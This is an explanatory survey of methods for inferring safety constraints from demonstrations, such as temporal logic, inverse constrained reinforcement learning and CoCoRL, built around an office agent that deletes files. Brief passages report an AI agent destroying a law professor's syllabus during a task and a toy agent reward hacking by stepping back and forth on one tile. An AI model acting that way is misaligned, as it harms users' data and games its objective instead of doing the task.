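# Learning Safety Specifications from Demonstrations, and What Contaminated Data Does to the Learned Rules

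## Safety specifications, demonstrations and traces

A safety specification is a precise statement of what an autonomous agent may and may not do. Engineers have mostly written these specifications by hand, but researchers in robotics, formal methods and machine learning have also built programs that infer them from demonstrations, which are recorded performances of a task used as examples of acceptable behaviour. The learned rules can then restrain robots, vehicles, software or agents built on large language models (LLMs). Most of these programs treat all recorded behaviour as safe. If some of it was unsafe, the learned rules may permit behaviour that they should forbid.

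### An agent that deletes files

Our example is an office agent, an LLM that tidies a company's shared folders by calling tools. It can list a folder, read a file, back up the folder, delete a file or send a message. The company has kept records of 100 runs. In 40 of them the agent backed up the folder and later deleted something, and in the other 60 it deleted nothing. The staff who supervise the agent follow an unwritten rule that it must back up the folder before deleting anything. For simplicity, we assume that one backup covers the whole folder and that the agent takes one action at a time.

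The ordered record of a run is a trace. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, a system that revises the safety rules of LLM agents, define it as a sequence of events, each holding a timestamp, an event type, a snapshot of the state, the action and the tool's output. In shortened form, one of the 40 runs with a deletion looks like this:

| Step | Action | Tool output | Backup exists afterwards |
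|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the folder "Contracts" | 12 files | No |
| 2 | Back up the folder | Copy saved | Yes |
| 3 | Delete "draft_old.docx" | File removed | Yes |

Swapping steps 2 and 3 makes the same three tool calls break the rule. The text of the delete command is the same either way, so a filter that checks only that text cannot distinguish the two orders.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reports of agents harming files, found deletions in 39% of the reports and overwriting or other writes in 44%. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware described one such case in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The agent destroyed the syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps copies online.

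Software can enforce the unwritten rule once someone has made it explicit. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and an enforcement. Here the trigger would be an attempted deletion, and the check would be whether the trace so far lacks a backup. The enforcement could be to stop the agent, ask the user, or make the backup first. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about order while the model is generating a tool call. Agent-C keeps the trace, provisionally appends the proposed call, and uses a logic solver to check whether the longer trace still satisfies the rule. If it does not, the model must generate a different call. On customer-service tasks in retail and air travel, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for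 GPT-5, and both models completed slightly more tasks. These percentages measure compliance with rules that the developers supplied, and Agent-C would enforce a mistaken rule just as strictly.

### Why learn a rule instead of writing it

Some rules are tacit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that constraints are hardest to write down when they vary with time or context or rest on an expert's own experience. They give the example of the gap a driver leaves when merging onto a highway, which can be smaller in slow, dense traffic but must be larger at speed in bad weather. The office rule also has exceptions that depend on context. Most people would let the agent delete a temporary file without a backup, and a sample rule from Ma and colleagues makes almost exactly this exception by blocking destructive file operations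 unless they target temporary files. Rules also differ between organisations. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that adjusts medication doses by itself, which a hospital may regard as unsafe and a research laboratory may allow.

Another reason to learn constraints from demonstrations is the number of them. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, think it impractical for a user to program every constraint that a robot should obey across all its tasks. Even a finished list doesn't stay correct because, as Ma and colleagues point out, models, tools and prompts keep changing.

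The formal languages are also difficult to use. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students and researchers on linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for statements about the order of events. Both groups made errors, most often when turning an English sentence into a formula, which is what people writing rules have to do. The study grew out of a research talk in which a roboticist's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

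An LLM might be able to translate English rules into a formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. But Kamath and colleagues report that frontier models can translate English policies into Agent-C's language. Their finding is probably the better guide to current models, but translation only helps with a rule that somebody can already state in English.

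People who review learned rules still need to be able to read formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this skill by asking 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic constraints would keep a simulated agent safe and let it finish its task. Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the specifications, which made them worse at catching faulty ones.

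### Copying, rewards and rules

A program can learn at least three different things from a set of demonstrations, the most direct being the behaviour itself. In imitation learning by behaviour cloning, a model learns to map each situation to the action that the demonstrator took there. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), for example, a teacher agent running on GPT-5.2 received a full list of safety requirements and produced 270 successful trajectories over 30 tasks. A student model then trained on trajectories from 24 of those tasks but never received the list. Whatever the student learned about safety is stored in its weights, where nobody can read it as a rule or give it to another agent. According to Liu and colleagues, a small error in cloned behaviour also takes the agent into situations that the demonstrator never met, where further errors follow.

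Inverse reinforcement learning instead recovers a reward, a score that the demonstrator seems to have been maximising, in which unsafe acts carry a penalty. Liu and colleagues use a shortest-path problem to show how a penalty differs from a prohibition, and the same arithmetic applies to the office example. Suppose that deleting at once scores 10 points and backing up first scores 9, because it takes longer. The demonstrator always backs up. A penalty of 1.5 for deleting without a backup explains this, since 8.5 is less than 9. If the agent moves to a slower server, where backing up first scores only 8, the penalised shortcut still scores 8.5 and the agent takes it. A constraint that forbids the shortcut would have ruled it out on both servers. Chou and colleagues make the same point about a car, which must avoid collisions outright and not merely be penalised for them. Liu and colleagues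 do, however, describe training with a penalty as more stable.

Learning a specification means inferring what is forbidden, separately from any one agent's behaviour. The specification may be a formula, a set of forbidden states or an automaton, which is a diagram of states and transitions that accepts some sequences of events and rejects others. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), for instance, describes a method that learns a probabilistic automaton from demonstrations and uses it to plan in other environments and on other robots.

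### Decision processes and two strengths of constraint

Much of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as which files exist and whether there is a backup. An action is what the agent does next. A reward is the number the agent receives for that action in that state, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. States, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to another, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything from the past that matters for what comes next. The office agent's state therefore needs an entry for the backup, because otherwise the rule would depend on history that the state leaves out.

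A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c$ and a limit $\epsilon$. The agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible runs, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. Suppose the cost is 1 for every deletion without an earlier backup and 0 for everything else. With $\epsilon=0$ the constraint is hard, and the agent may never make such a deletion. With $\epsilon=0.05$ the constraint is soft, and ignoring the discount, the agent may average one such deletion per 20 runs. A single run may contain several if enough others contain none.

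### Saying it in temporal logic

In LTL, a trace lists which basic statements are true at each step. Here $d$ means "the agent deletes a file at this step" and $b$ means "the agent backs up the folder at this step". The operator "always" requires a statement to be true at every step, so "always not $d$" bans deletion. "Eventually" requires a statement to be true at least once, so "eventually $b$" is satisfied by a backup at any step, even after a deletion.

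"Until" links two statements, and it is easy to misread. In the plain-English table that Greenman and colleagues provide, "$x$ until $y$" means that $y$ eventually holds and that $x$ holds up to that point. "Not $d$ until $b$" therefore forbids early deletion but also insists on a backup in every run, including one in which the agent only reads a file. The weak form of until, one of the derived operators that Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, list in their survey of LTL learning, drops that demand. Four short runs show the differences:

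| Run | Always not $d$ | Eventually $b$ | Not $d$ until $b$ | Not $d$ weak-until $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, back up, delete | Breaks | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| List, delete, back up | Breaks | Satisfies | Breaks | Breaks |
| List, read | Satisfies | Breaks | Breaks | Satisfies |
| List, delete | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |

Only the last column matches what the staff mean.

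### Three kinds of evidence

A learner may have only positive traces, those labelled safe. This is common where negative traces, those labelled unsafe, are dangerous to collect. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, mention medical devices and self-driving cars, where a negative example could mean an injured patient or pedestrian.

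Positive traces alone don't determine the rule. All 100 office runs satisfy "allow everything", which is the LTL formula "true", but they also satisfy "allow exactly these 100 runs and nothing else". The intended rule lies between these two, as do many accidental ones. For example, if the agent never deleted more than five files in a run, "at most five deletions" also fits. Roy and colleagues cite Gold's 1967 result that for broad classes of models, including finite automata and LTL formulas over finite traces, no learner can be sure of finding the right one from positive examples, however many it sees. They limit the size of the formula and look for one within that limit that permits as little as possible. This makes the problem well defined, but the learned rule then depends heavily on the limit, ranging from "allow everything" when the limit is very low to a list of the 100 runs when it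 is very high.

Any negative trace rules out "allow everything". For an office agent, negative traces are also fairly easy to collect, because users label them as they work by approving or rejecting proposed tool calls, as Ma and colleagues note. Neider and Roy state the usual task as finding the smallest formula that every positive trace satisfies and every negative trace violates. The result depends on which negative traces are included. Suppose the only one is a run that starts with a deletion. None of the 100 safe runs starts that way, so the tiny formula "not $d$", which in LTL applies only to the first step, separates the two groups. A program looking for the smallest formula would return it instead of the real rule, and the agent could delete freely from its second step on. Adding a rejected run that lists the folder first and then deletes would rule out "not $d$", because that run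 satisfies it.

The remaining kind of evidence is positive traces plus a known reward. Chou and colleagues observe that if a demonstrator chose the best safe way to do a task, any way that would have earned more reward must have been unsafe. Suppose the office agent earns more reward for finishing in fewer steps, yet in 40 runs it used a step to make a backup that the clean-up itself did not need. Skipping the backup would have earned more reward, so some constraint must forbid skipping it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) builds on such inferences, which in effect supply the missing negative traces.

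Even so, Liu and colleagues warn that several different constraints can explain the same demonstrations. In the office example, the 40 runs support "a run with a deletion must contain a backup" and "no deletion before a backup" equally well. Deleting first and backing up afterwards takes exactly as many steps as the correct order, so the reward gives no reason to think it is forbidden.

### The purity assumption and the two errors

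All of this reasoning relies on the purity assumption, that every trace presented as safe obeys the true specification. The standard formulations build this in by requiring the learned specification to accept every such trace. Chou and colleagues divide the space of situations into cells, mark each cell safe or unsafe, and require every cell that a demonstration passes through to be safe. In the first ICRL method that Liu and colleagues present, the set of forbidden trajectories cannot contain any demonstrated trajectory. Neider and Roy's basic task accepts only formulas that all the positive traces satisfy.

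A learned rule is over-permissive if it allows some behaviour that the true specification forbids, and over-restrictive if it forbids some behaviour that the true specification allows. For the office agent, "allow everything" is over-permissive, and "always not $d$" is over-restrictive because it blocks deletions that follow a backup. The rule "eventually $b$" is both, because it allows a deletion followed by a backup and rejects a run that only reads.

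An over-restrictive rule is easier to notice than an over-permissive one because it interrupts legitimate work. The user may not notice an over-permissive rule until a file is missing. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, among reports where the user's awareness was clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed only later, and 8% were still unaware of it. The true share of unnoticed losses is presumably higher, since people seldom report harm they haven't noticed.

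## Inferring constraints from what experts avoid

The agent gave up reward to make a backup in 40 of the office runs, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) treats such a sacrifice as evidence of a constraint. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is quicker. The real lower bridge has a lion on it, but the training simulator leaves the lion out, so an agent trained on reward alone learns to cross there. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge. A learner that sees the expert lose time can conclude that the lower bridge is off limits, even without learning why.

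### What the inference assumes

The learner needs the reward function to identify when the expert gave up reward. If the expert enjoys the view from the upper bridge, the longer route may have the higher reward, and taking it is then no evidence of a constraint. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that ICRL methods generally assume a known reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues think this assumption is often reasonable. They argue that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing these other things", and that the first half is usually easy to write down.

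The expert also has to be close to optimal, because someone who picks bridges at random will use the upper one half the time whether or not there is a lion.

Finally, the expert has to obey the constraint. This purity assumption stops the learner from forbidding anything the expert did. Without it, the learner could not rule out that the detour itself is forbidden and that the expert routinely violates the constraint.

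### A shortcut and a detour

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut with a reward of 10 or a detour with a reward of 8, and that all 50 demonstrations take the detour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge a proposed constraint by how probable it makes the demonstrations. They use the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward. For an environment without randomness it reads

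$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z_C},\qquad Z_C=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\beta r(\tau')}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau').$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $r(\tau)$ is its total reward, and $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory avoids everything in $C$ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $Z_C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $\beta$ describes how reliably the expert chooses trajectories with higher reward. At $\beta=0$ the expert chooses at random among the permitted trajectories, and at very large $\beta$ the expert almost always takes the best one.

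With $\beta=1$ and no constraint, the shortcut has probability $e^{10}/(e^{10}+e^{8})=0.881$ and the detour has probability 0.119. The log-likelihood of 50 detours is then $50\ln 0.119$, or about −106. If $C$ contains the shortcut, the detour is the only route left, so it has probability 1 and the log-likelihood is 0. Forbidding the shortcut therefore raises the log-likelihood by about 106, which makes the demonstrations about $e^{106}$ times more probable with the constraint than without it.

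Changing the assumptions about the expert changes the strength of the evidence:

| Expert | Probability of the detour without a constraint | Gain in log-likelihood from the ban |
|---|---|---|
| As above, $\beta=1$ | 0.12 | 106.3 |
| More reliable, $\beta=2$ | 0.02 | 200.9 |
| Chooses at random, $\beta=0$ | 0.50 | 34.7 |
| $\beta=1$, but values the detour at 13 | 0.95 | 2.4 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the assumed reward. An expert who values the detour at 13 would take it almost every time anyway, so the ban explains hardly anything. But a learner that wrongly sets the detour's value at 8 will still calculate a gain of 106 and forbid a safe route. The model is even more sensitive to the assumption that experts obey the ban, since a single demonstration of the shortcut has probability zero under the ban and would rule the ban out.

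### How much to forbid

The same calculation works for any constraint. If a constraint removes trajectories that together had probability $q$, each remaining trajectory becomes more probable by a factor of $1/(1-q)$, and the log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations rises by $-N\ln(1-q)$. The constraint that raises the likelihood most is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration, and if any set of trajectories can be forbidden, it forbids everything the expert did not do.

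ICRL methods therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data well. Scobee and Sastry start with no constraints, add the one that raises the likelihood most, and repeat. They tested this on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. The version in Liu and colleagues' survey also applies a penalty $\alpha$ for each constraint, so the learner adds one only if the gain exceeds the penalty.

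Even with a penalty, a learner that underestimates how consistently the expert chooses the best route can mistake the expert's second choice for a forbidden one. For example, the robot might also have a safe side road with a reward of 7.5, which the expert never uses because a better permitted route exists. Once the learner has banned the shortcut, the model with $\beta=1$ gives the side road a probability of 0.38. Its absence from 50 demonstrations is then very unlikely under the model, and banning it raises the log-likelihood by 23.7. With $\beta=10$, which assumes a more consistent expert, the gain is only 0.3. A penalty of 5 would therefore prevent the mistake with $\beta=10$ but not with $\beta=1$. Bayesian and confidence-aware variants attach a degree of certainty to each constraint, but the basic method returns a single set of constraints.

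### Training a policy and a constraint in turn

Adding constraints one at a time works on a small grid. A walking robot with continuous joint angles has far too many states to try individually, and Scobee and Sastry's method also needs to know how actions change the state. Anwar and colleagues replace the indicator with a neural network, the feasibility function $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The feasibility of a whole trajectory is the product of the values at its steps. Training then alternates between a policy and the constraint:

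1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while the current $\zeta_\theta$ restrains it.
2. Sample trajectories from that policy.
3. Adjust $\zeta_\theta$ so that it rises on the demonstrated steps and falls on the steps the policy took.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop when the policy behaves like the expert.

The adjustment in step 3 follows the gradient of the log-likelihood,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\hat\tau_j),$$

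where the $\tau_i$ are demonstrations and the $\hat\tau_j$ are the policy's trajectories. On steps that both make equally often, the two terms cancel. In the two-route case the policy begins by taking the shortcut 88% of the time, which the demonstrations never do, so its feasibility falls. If the detour stays at 1, the effect is as follows:

| Feasibility of the shortcut | Probability that the policy takes it | Log-likelihood of the 50 demonstrations |
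|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | −106.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | −77.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | −27.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | −3.6 |

Because the network never outputs exactly 0, the policy solves a soft problem with a very small cost limit. Another term in the objective pulls $\zeta_\theta$ towards 1, which serves as the penalty on the number of constraints. Training a new policy for every adjustment would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse old trajectories, reweight them to reflect the new constraint, and stop when the old and new policies differ too much.

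"Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning" (ICRL) tested its method on a small track where an agent should drive clockwise and earns 3 points for each step onto a marked tile. An agent trained on the reward alone stepped back and forth on one tile, a standard case of reward hacking. ICRL learned from demonstrations to drive round the track. It was also tested on two simulated robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged one called Ant. The hidden constraint there banned moving too far backwards, and ICRL again matched the expert.

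As a harder test, Anwar and colleagues applied the constraint learned from the Ant to a simple point-shaped robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs. Both reached expert-level reward. Two comparison methods, one of which had done equally well on the original Ant, produced constraints that were too restrictive for the new robots. Under these constraints, the robots committed no violations but earned less reward than an agent that ignored constraints, so counting violations alone would not have revealed the problem.

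*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) traces two weaknesses of the feasibility function to the multiplication over steps. One doubtful step can make a whole trajectory look forbidden, which leads to timid behaviour. A value near 0.5 may also fail to deter the agent from a high-reward route, as in the table, where the policy still takes the shortcut 79% of the time at 0.5. The paper's algorithm scores individual actions by a mixture of reward and safety, and tries to keep the scores of unfamiliar actions below those of demonstrated ones. However, it produces only a policy, not a constraint that another agent could use.

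In step 2, the learner lowers the feasibility of the shortcut because its own policy keeps taking it, so a physical robot might have to break the rule many times to learn it. Anwar and colleagues' method therefore depends on a simulator, and they name learning from logs alone as future work.

### Cheaper paths that must be unsafe

Chou and colleagues infer constraints by logic instead of probability. They suspect a trajectory of violating a constraint if it has a lower cost than an optimal demonstration, has the same start and goal, and respects the robot's known dynamics and control limits. Their program searches for such trajectories by hit-and-run sampling. It starts at one point in the space of lower-cost trajectories, moves a random distance in a random direction without leaving that space, and repeats.

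As described earlier, Chou and colleagues divide the space of situations into cells and mark every cell on a demonstration safe. A cheaper trajectory adds the requirement that at least one of its cells be unsafe. With $O(z)=1$ for an unsafe cell and $O(z)=0$ for a safe one, the program must satisfy

$$\sum_{z\in\text{demonstration}}O(z)=0,\qquad\sum_{z\in\text{cheaper trajectory}}O(z)\ge 1.$$

A long trajectory is weak evidence about which cell is unsafe, because it could be any cell the trajectory passes through. The program therefore also changes short pieces of a demonstration and leaves the rest as it was. If only one point has moved, the cell it moved into must be unsafe.

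In a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible maps of which cells are forbidden. One demonstration left 262,144 of them, and adding the lower-cost trajectories that the expert avoided cut that to 11,648. Four demonstrations alone left 256 maps, and adding the lower-cost trajectories left 3. These three maps differed in two cells, and no further task could have distinguished them, because every lower-cost path through one of the uncertain cells also crossed another cell that might have made the path unsafe.

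Chou and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If a robot moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ per step, the cells that the method can prove unsafe all lie within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the forbidden region. A path to the middle has to cross the outer layer, so the outer layer alone can explain why the path is unsafe. The cost function also limits what the method can learn. When cost is path length, a straight demonstration reveals no unsafe cells, since no shorter path exists.

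A cell counts as proven unsafe only if marking it safe would leave the program without a solution. Under Chou and colleagues' conditions on step size or on the grid, the proven set lies inside the true forbidden region, so the learned rule does not forbid safe states. It still permits unsafe states in the region's interior unless the user adds an assumption, such as that forbidden regions are smooth and connected.

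The method can also accommodate a slightly wasteful expert. If a demonstration costs at most $1+\delta$ times as much as the best safe route, only trajectories that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$ are certain to be unsafe. With $\delta=0.25$ and a demonstration that costs 10, the threshold is 8, so a path that costs 7.9 must be unsafe, but one that costs 9 may be safe. In an experiment where people steered a simulated car around a box, Chou and colleagues treated any trajectory below 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe and steadily lowered that probability as the cost rose from 90% to 100%. This experiment had the highest error of all those they ran.

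### Several tasks, one constraint

A side road that no demonstration uses may be forbidden or merely unnecessary, and demonstrations of a single task can't show which. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains why single-task learners tend to forbid it. Training usually rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions, so the policy eventually visits every state it can reach. The constraint that best separates the policy from the expert then forbids every state the expert did not visit.

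If a second set of deliveries goes to an address on the side road, experts will drive there and the learner can no longer forbid that road. Kim and colleagues build on this by collecting demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but the same safety constraint. They describe learning as a game between two players. One trains a policy for each task to maximize reward under the current constraint. The other picks the constraint that assigns the highest cost to those policies relative to the experts, pooled over all tasks.

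The test used a maze whose walls the simulated Ant could walk through but should not. The demonstrations covered ten tasks, each with its own goal. A constraint learned from one task included imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them or taking their maximum did not help. One constraint trained on all ten tasks together came close to the real walls.

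Recovering the constraint exactly would take much more data. Kim and colleagues show that in a finite environment it requires as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must have been able to earn more reward by breaking the constraint. Even a five-by-five grid with four actions has 100 such pairs. They regard exact recovery as the wrong goal, because an agent only needs the constraint to be right where its rewards will lead it. For a single task, they prove that enough rounds of the game yield a constraint under which a policy earns at least as much as the expert and breaks the true constraint hardly more than the expert did. The expert need not be optimal for this. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the learner did not find the exact constraint, but its policy earned more than the noisy expert and was just as safe. However,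 the guarantee only compares the policy with the expert, so it provides little assurance of safety if the expert was unsafe.

Even in ideal conditions, these methods may recover more than the set of failure states. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal learner finds the backward reachable set, which contains both the failure states and the states from which failure is unavoidable. A car two metres from a wall at full speed has not crashed, but a careful driver is never in that state, so the learner forbids it. The resulting constraint suits the car the expert drove, but a car with better brakes could recover from some of the forbidden states, and one with worse brakes could not avoid crashing from some of the allowed ones. Yang and Sibai also note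 that the learned constraint becomes too restrictive if an expert departs from the reward-seeking route for reasons other than safety.

### Experts whose rewards are unknown

Drivers on the same road follow the same rules but have different goals. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a method that groups demonstrations by goal, estimates a reward for each group, and infers one set of constraints for all of them. It explains each group's behavior by both the estimated reward and the shared constraints.

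In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer constraints without using the demonstrators' rewards. They describe each demonstrated policy by its expected totals for features such as time spent speeding and time spent tailgating. They assume that each constraint limits a weighted sum of these totals, so if two policies are safe, any mixture of them is too. Suppose one driver averages 4 seconds of speeding and no tailgating, and another averages no speeding and 6 seconds of tailgating. Tossing a coin to decide which driver to imitate gives an average of 2 seconds of speeding and 3 of tailgating. If both drivers are within every limit, that average must be as well. A policy with 4 seconds of speeding and 6 of tailgating is not a mixture of the two, and might break a limit that neither driver broke.

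Their method, CoCoRL, therefore permits exactly those policies whose feature totals are mixtures of the demonstrated ones. This set is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in it is safe if the demonstrations were, even when the experts were far from optimal, and that no larger set is certain to be safe without further assumptions. The experts' optimality affects only how well the resulting policy performs. If they are optimal or nearly so for a wide range of rewards, the permitted set grows until it contains the best safe policy for each new task of the same kind.

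They also show that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can fail here. The best policy that stays within a limit is sometimes random, such as taking a fast lane on half of all trips. Without constraints, there is always an optimal policy that isn't random. So whatever reward the learner infers, some optimal policy for that reward may be unsafe.

In a simulated intersection, CoCoRL learned from demonstrations of only left and right turns and then had to drive straight. It stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. With few demonstrations, the search sometimes found no policy inside CoCoRL's permitted set, so the car waited before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. Methods based on inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely.

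Kim and colleagues object that such a method makes the agent replay what experts did and so cannot generalise. This is fair when the features record every state and action separately, because the method then permits only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. It is less convincing when the features are broader. Driving straight was new in the intersection test, but its totals for speed and distance could still fall within the demonstrated range. However, the user has to choose features that capture the real constraints, and the permitted set is only as safe as the demonstrations. In the two-route case, CoCoRL would exclude a harmless shortcut just as it would a dangerous one, because without a reward it cannot distinguish whether experts gave something up by avoiding the shortcut or simply preferred the other route.

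### Counterfactual KKT

The methods that use a known reward must find out what the expert could have done instead. Anwar and colleagues explore in a simulator, and Chou and colleagues rely on exact knowledge of the dynamics. ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from a fixed dataset, needs extra records from policies that may have broken the rule. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) introduces Counterfactual KKT, which predicts the alternatives with a learned model. It trains one neural network on the expert's recorded transitions to predict the next state, and uses those predictions to train a second network $\hat c(s,a)$, which should be positive where behaviour is forbidden and at most zero where it is allowed.

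The letters KKT stand for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, who gave their names to a set of conditions that the solution of a smooth constrained problem normally satisfies. For a trajectory that maximises reward subject to $c\le 0$, the conditions are

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le 0,\qquad\lambda_t\ge 0,\qquad\lambda_t\,c(s_t,a_t)=0,\qquad\nabla L=0,$$

$$L=\sum_t\big[-r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda_t\,c(s_t,a_t)+\nu_t^{\top}(s_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t))\big].$$

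Here $f$ gives the next state, the multiplier $\nu_t$ accounts for the dynamics, and $\lambda_t$ measures how strongly the constraint restricts the expert at step $t$. The third condition makes $\lambda_t$ zero unless the expert is exactly at the boundary. Suppose a robot gets more reward the faster it goes, yet the expert holds it at 0.5 metres per second. If the dynamics don't explain why it goes no faster, then $\lambda_t$ must be positive and the boundary must lie at 0.5. If going faster than 0.5 didn't increase the reward, the expert's behaviour would not be evidence of a limit.

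Zhang and colleagues train $\hat c$ to satisfy approximate versions of these conditions on the demonstrations. An extra term discourages large negative values on the expert's steps, which keeps the boundary from drifting far from them. They treat each transition separately and ignore how the $\nu_t$ link one step to the next. When they tried the full conditions, training broke down numerically on two tasks and the reward collapsed on the others.

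The demonstrations contain only safe behaviour, so these conditions give little information about the rest of the space. Synthetic rollouts, which Zhang and colleagues call counterfactuals, are meant to supply that information. The program takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, adds random noise to the expert's actions, and uses the learned dynamics to predict where the altered actions would lead. It repeats this 64 times for each 24-step segment. It also predicts the outcome of the unaltered actions, so that both versions start from the same state and contain the same kind of model error. Each version's total reward includes an estimate $V$ of the reward still to come after the last step, because a burst of speed may earn more at first but end in a bad position. The program keeps the altered versions with a higher total than the unaltered one and trains $\hat c$ to be positive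 on them on average.

A lemma justifies keeping them. Write the value of $H$ steps of alternative actions as

$$J(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1})=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma^H V^{\star}(s_H).$$

The lemma assumes that the expert's trajectory is the best of all safe trajectories, that the alternative follows the true dynamics, and that $V^{\star}$ is the exact value of the best safe continuation, or minus infinity if there is none. Under these assumptions, any alternative with a higher $J$ than the expert's actions must break the constraint in at least one of its $H$ steps. If it broke none, following it for $H$ steps and then taking the best safe continuation would give a safe trajectory better than the expert's, which contradicts the first assumption.

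In practice, the program uses learned approximations of the dynamics and of $V$, so Zhang and colleagues do not expect the assumptions to hold exactly. They checked the rollouts against the true constraints on five simulated robot tasks, and at least 92% of those the program kept contained a real violation. The lemma doesn't identify which step broke the constraint, but the training treats the rollout's average as forbidden, which could wrongly mark its safe states as unsafe. In these tasks, between 75% and 100% of the rollouts' states were in fact unsafe, so the effect was limited. Rollout length mattered for some constraints. When the constraint limited HalfCheetah's position, none of the rollouts violated it at the first step, but 83% did at the last.

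Zhang and colleagues first compared the methods on four mazes with hidden obstacles. They measured the area where the learned and true unsafe regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707, and ICSDICE, the main baseline, averaged 0.425. The comparison marks the highest-scoring 15% of each map as unsafe for every method, so it tests whether a method finds the right places but is a poor test of whether it forbids the right amount.

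On the five robot tasks, Counterfactual KKT learned its constraint from about 50,000 expert transitions. ICSDICE used those plus 200,000 from policies that might break the rule. Agents trained with the constraint from Counterfactual KKT had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations. For an Ant with a speed limit, the average fell from 87.5 to 2.8 violating steps in an episode of 1,000. The two-legged Walker still broke its speed limit in 74 steps out of 1,000, down from 170, so a large relative improvement can still leave a robot unsafe. The Counterfactual KKT agents also learned their final policies partly from the suboptimal records, after the learned constraint had filtered them. The method therefore needs no unsafe data to learn the constraint, but the experiments don't show that the whole process works without it.

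Zhang and colleagues also trained $\hat c$ with each half of the method alone and recorded what share of the suboptimal transitions it allowed:

| Task | True constraint | KKT conditions only | Rollouts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| Ant, joint limit | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot-joint limit | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position limit | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
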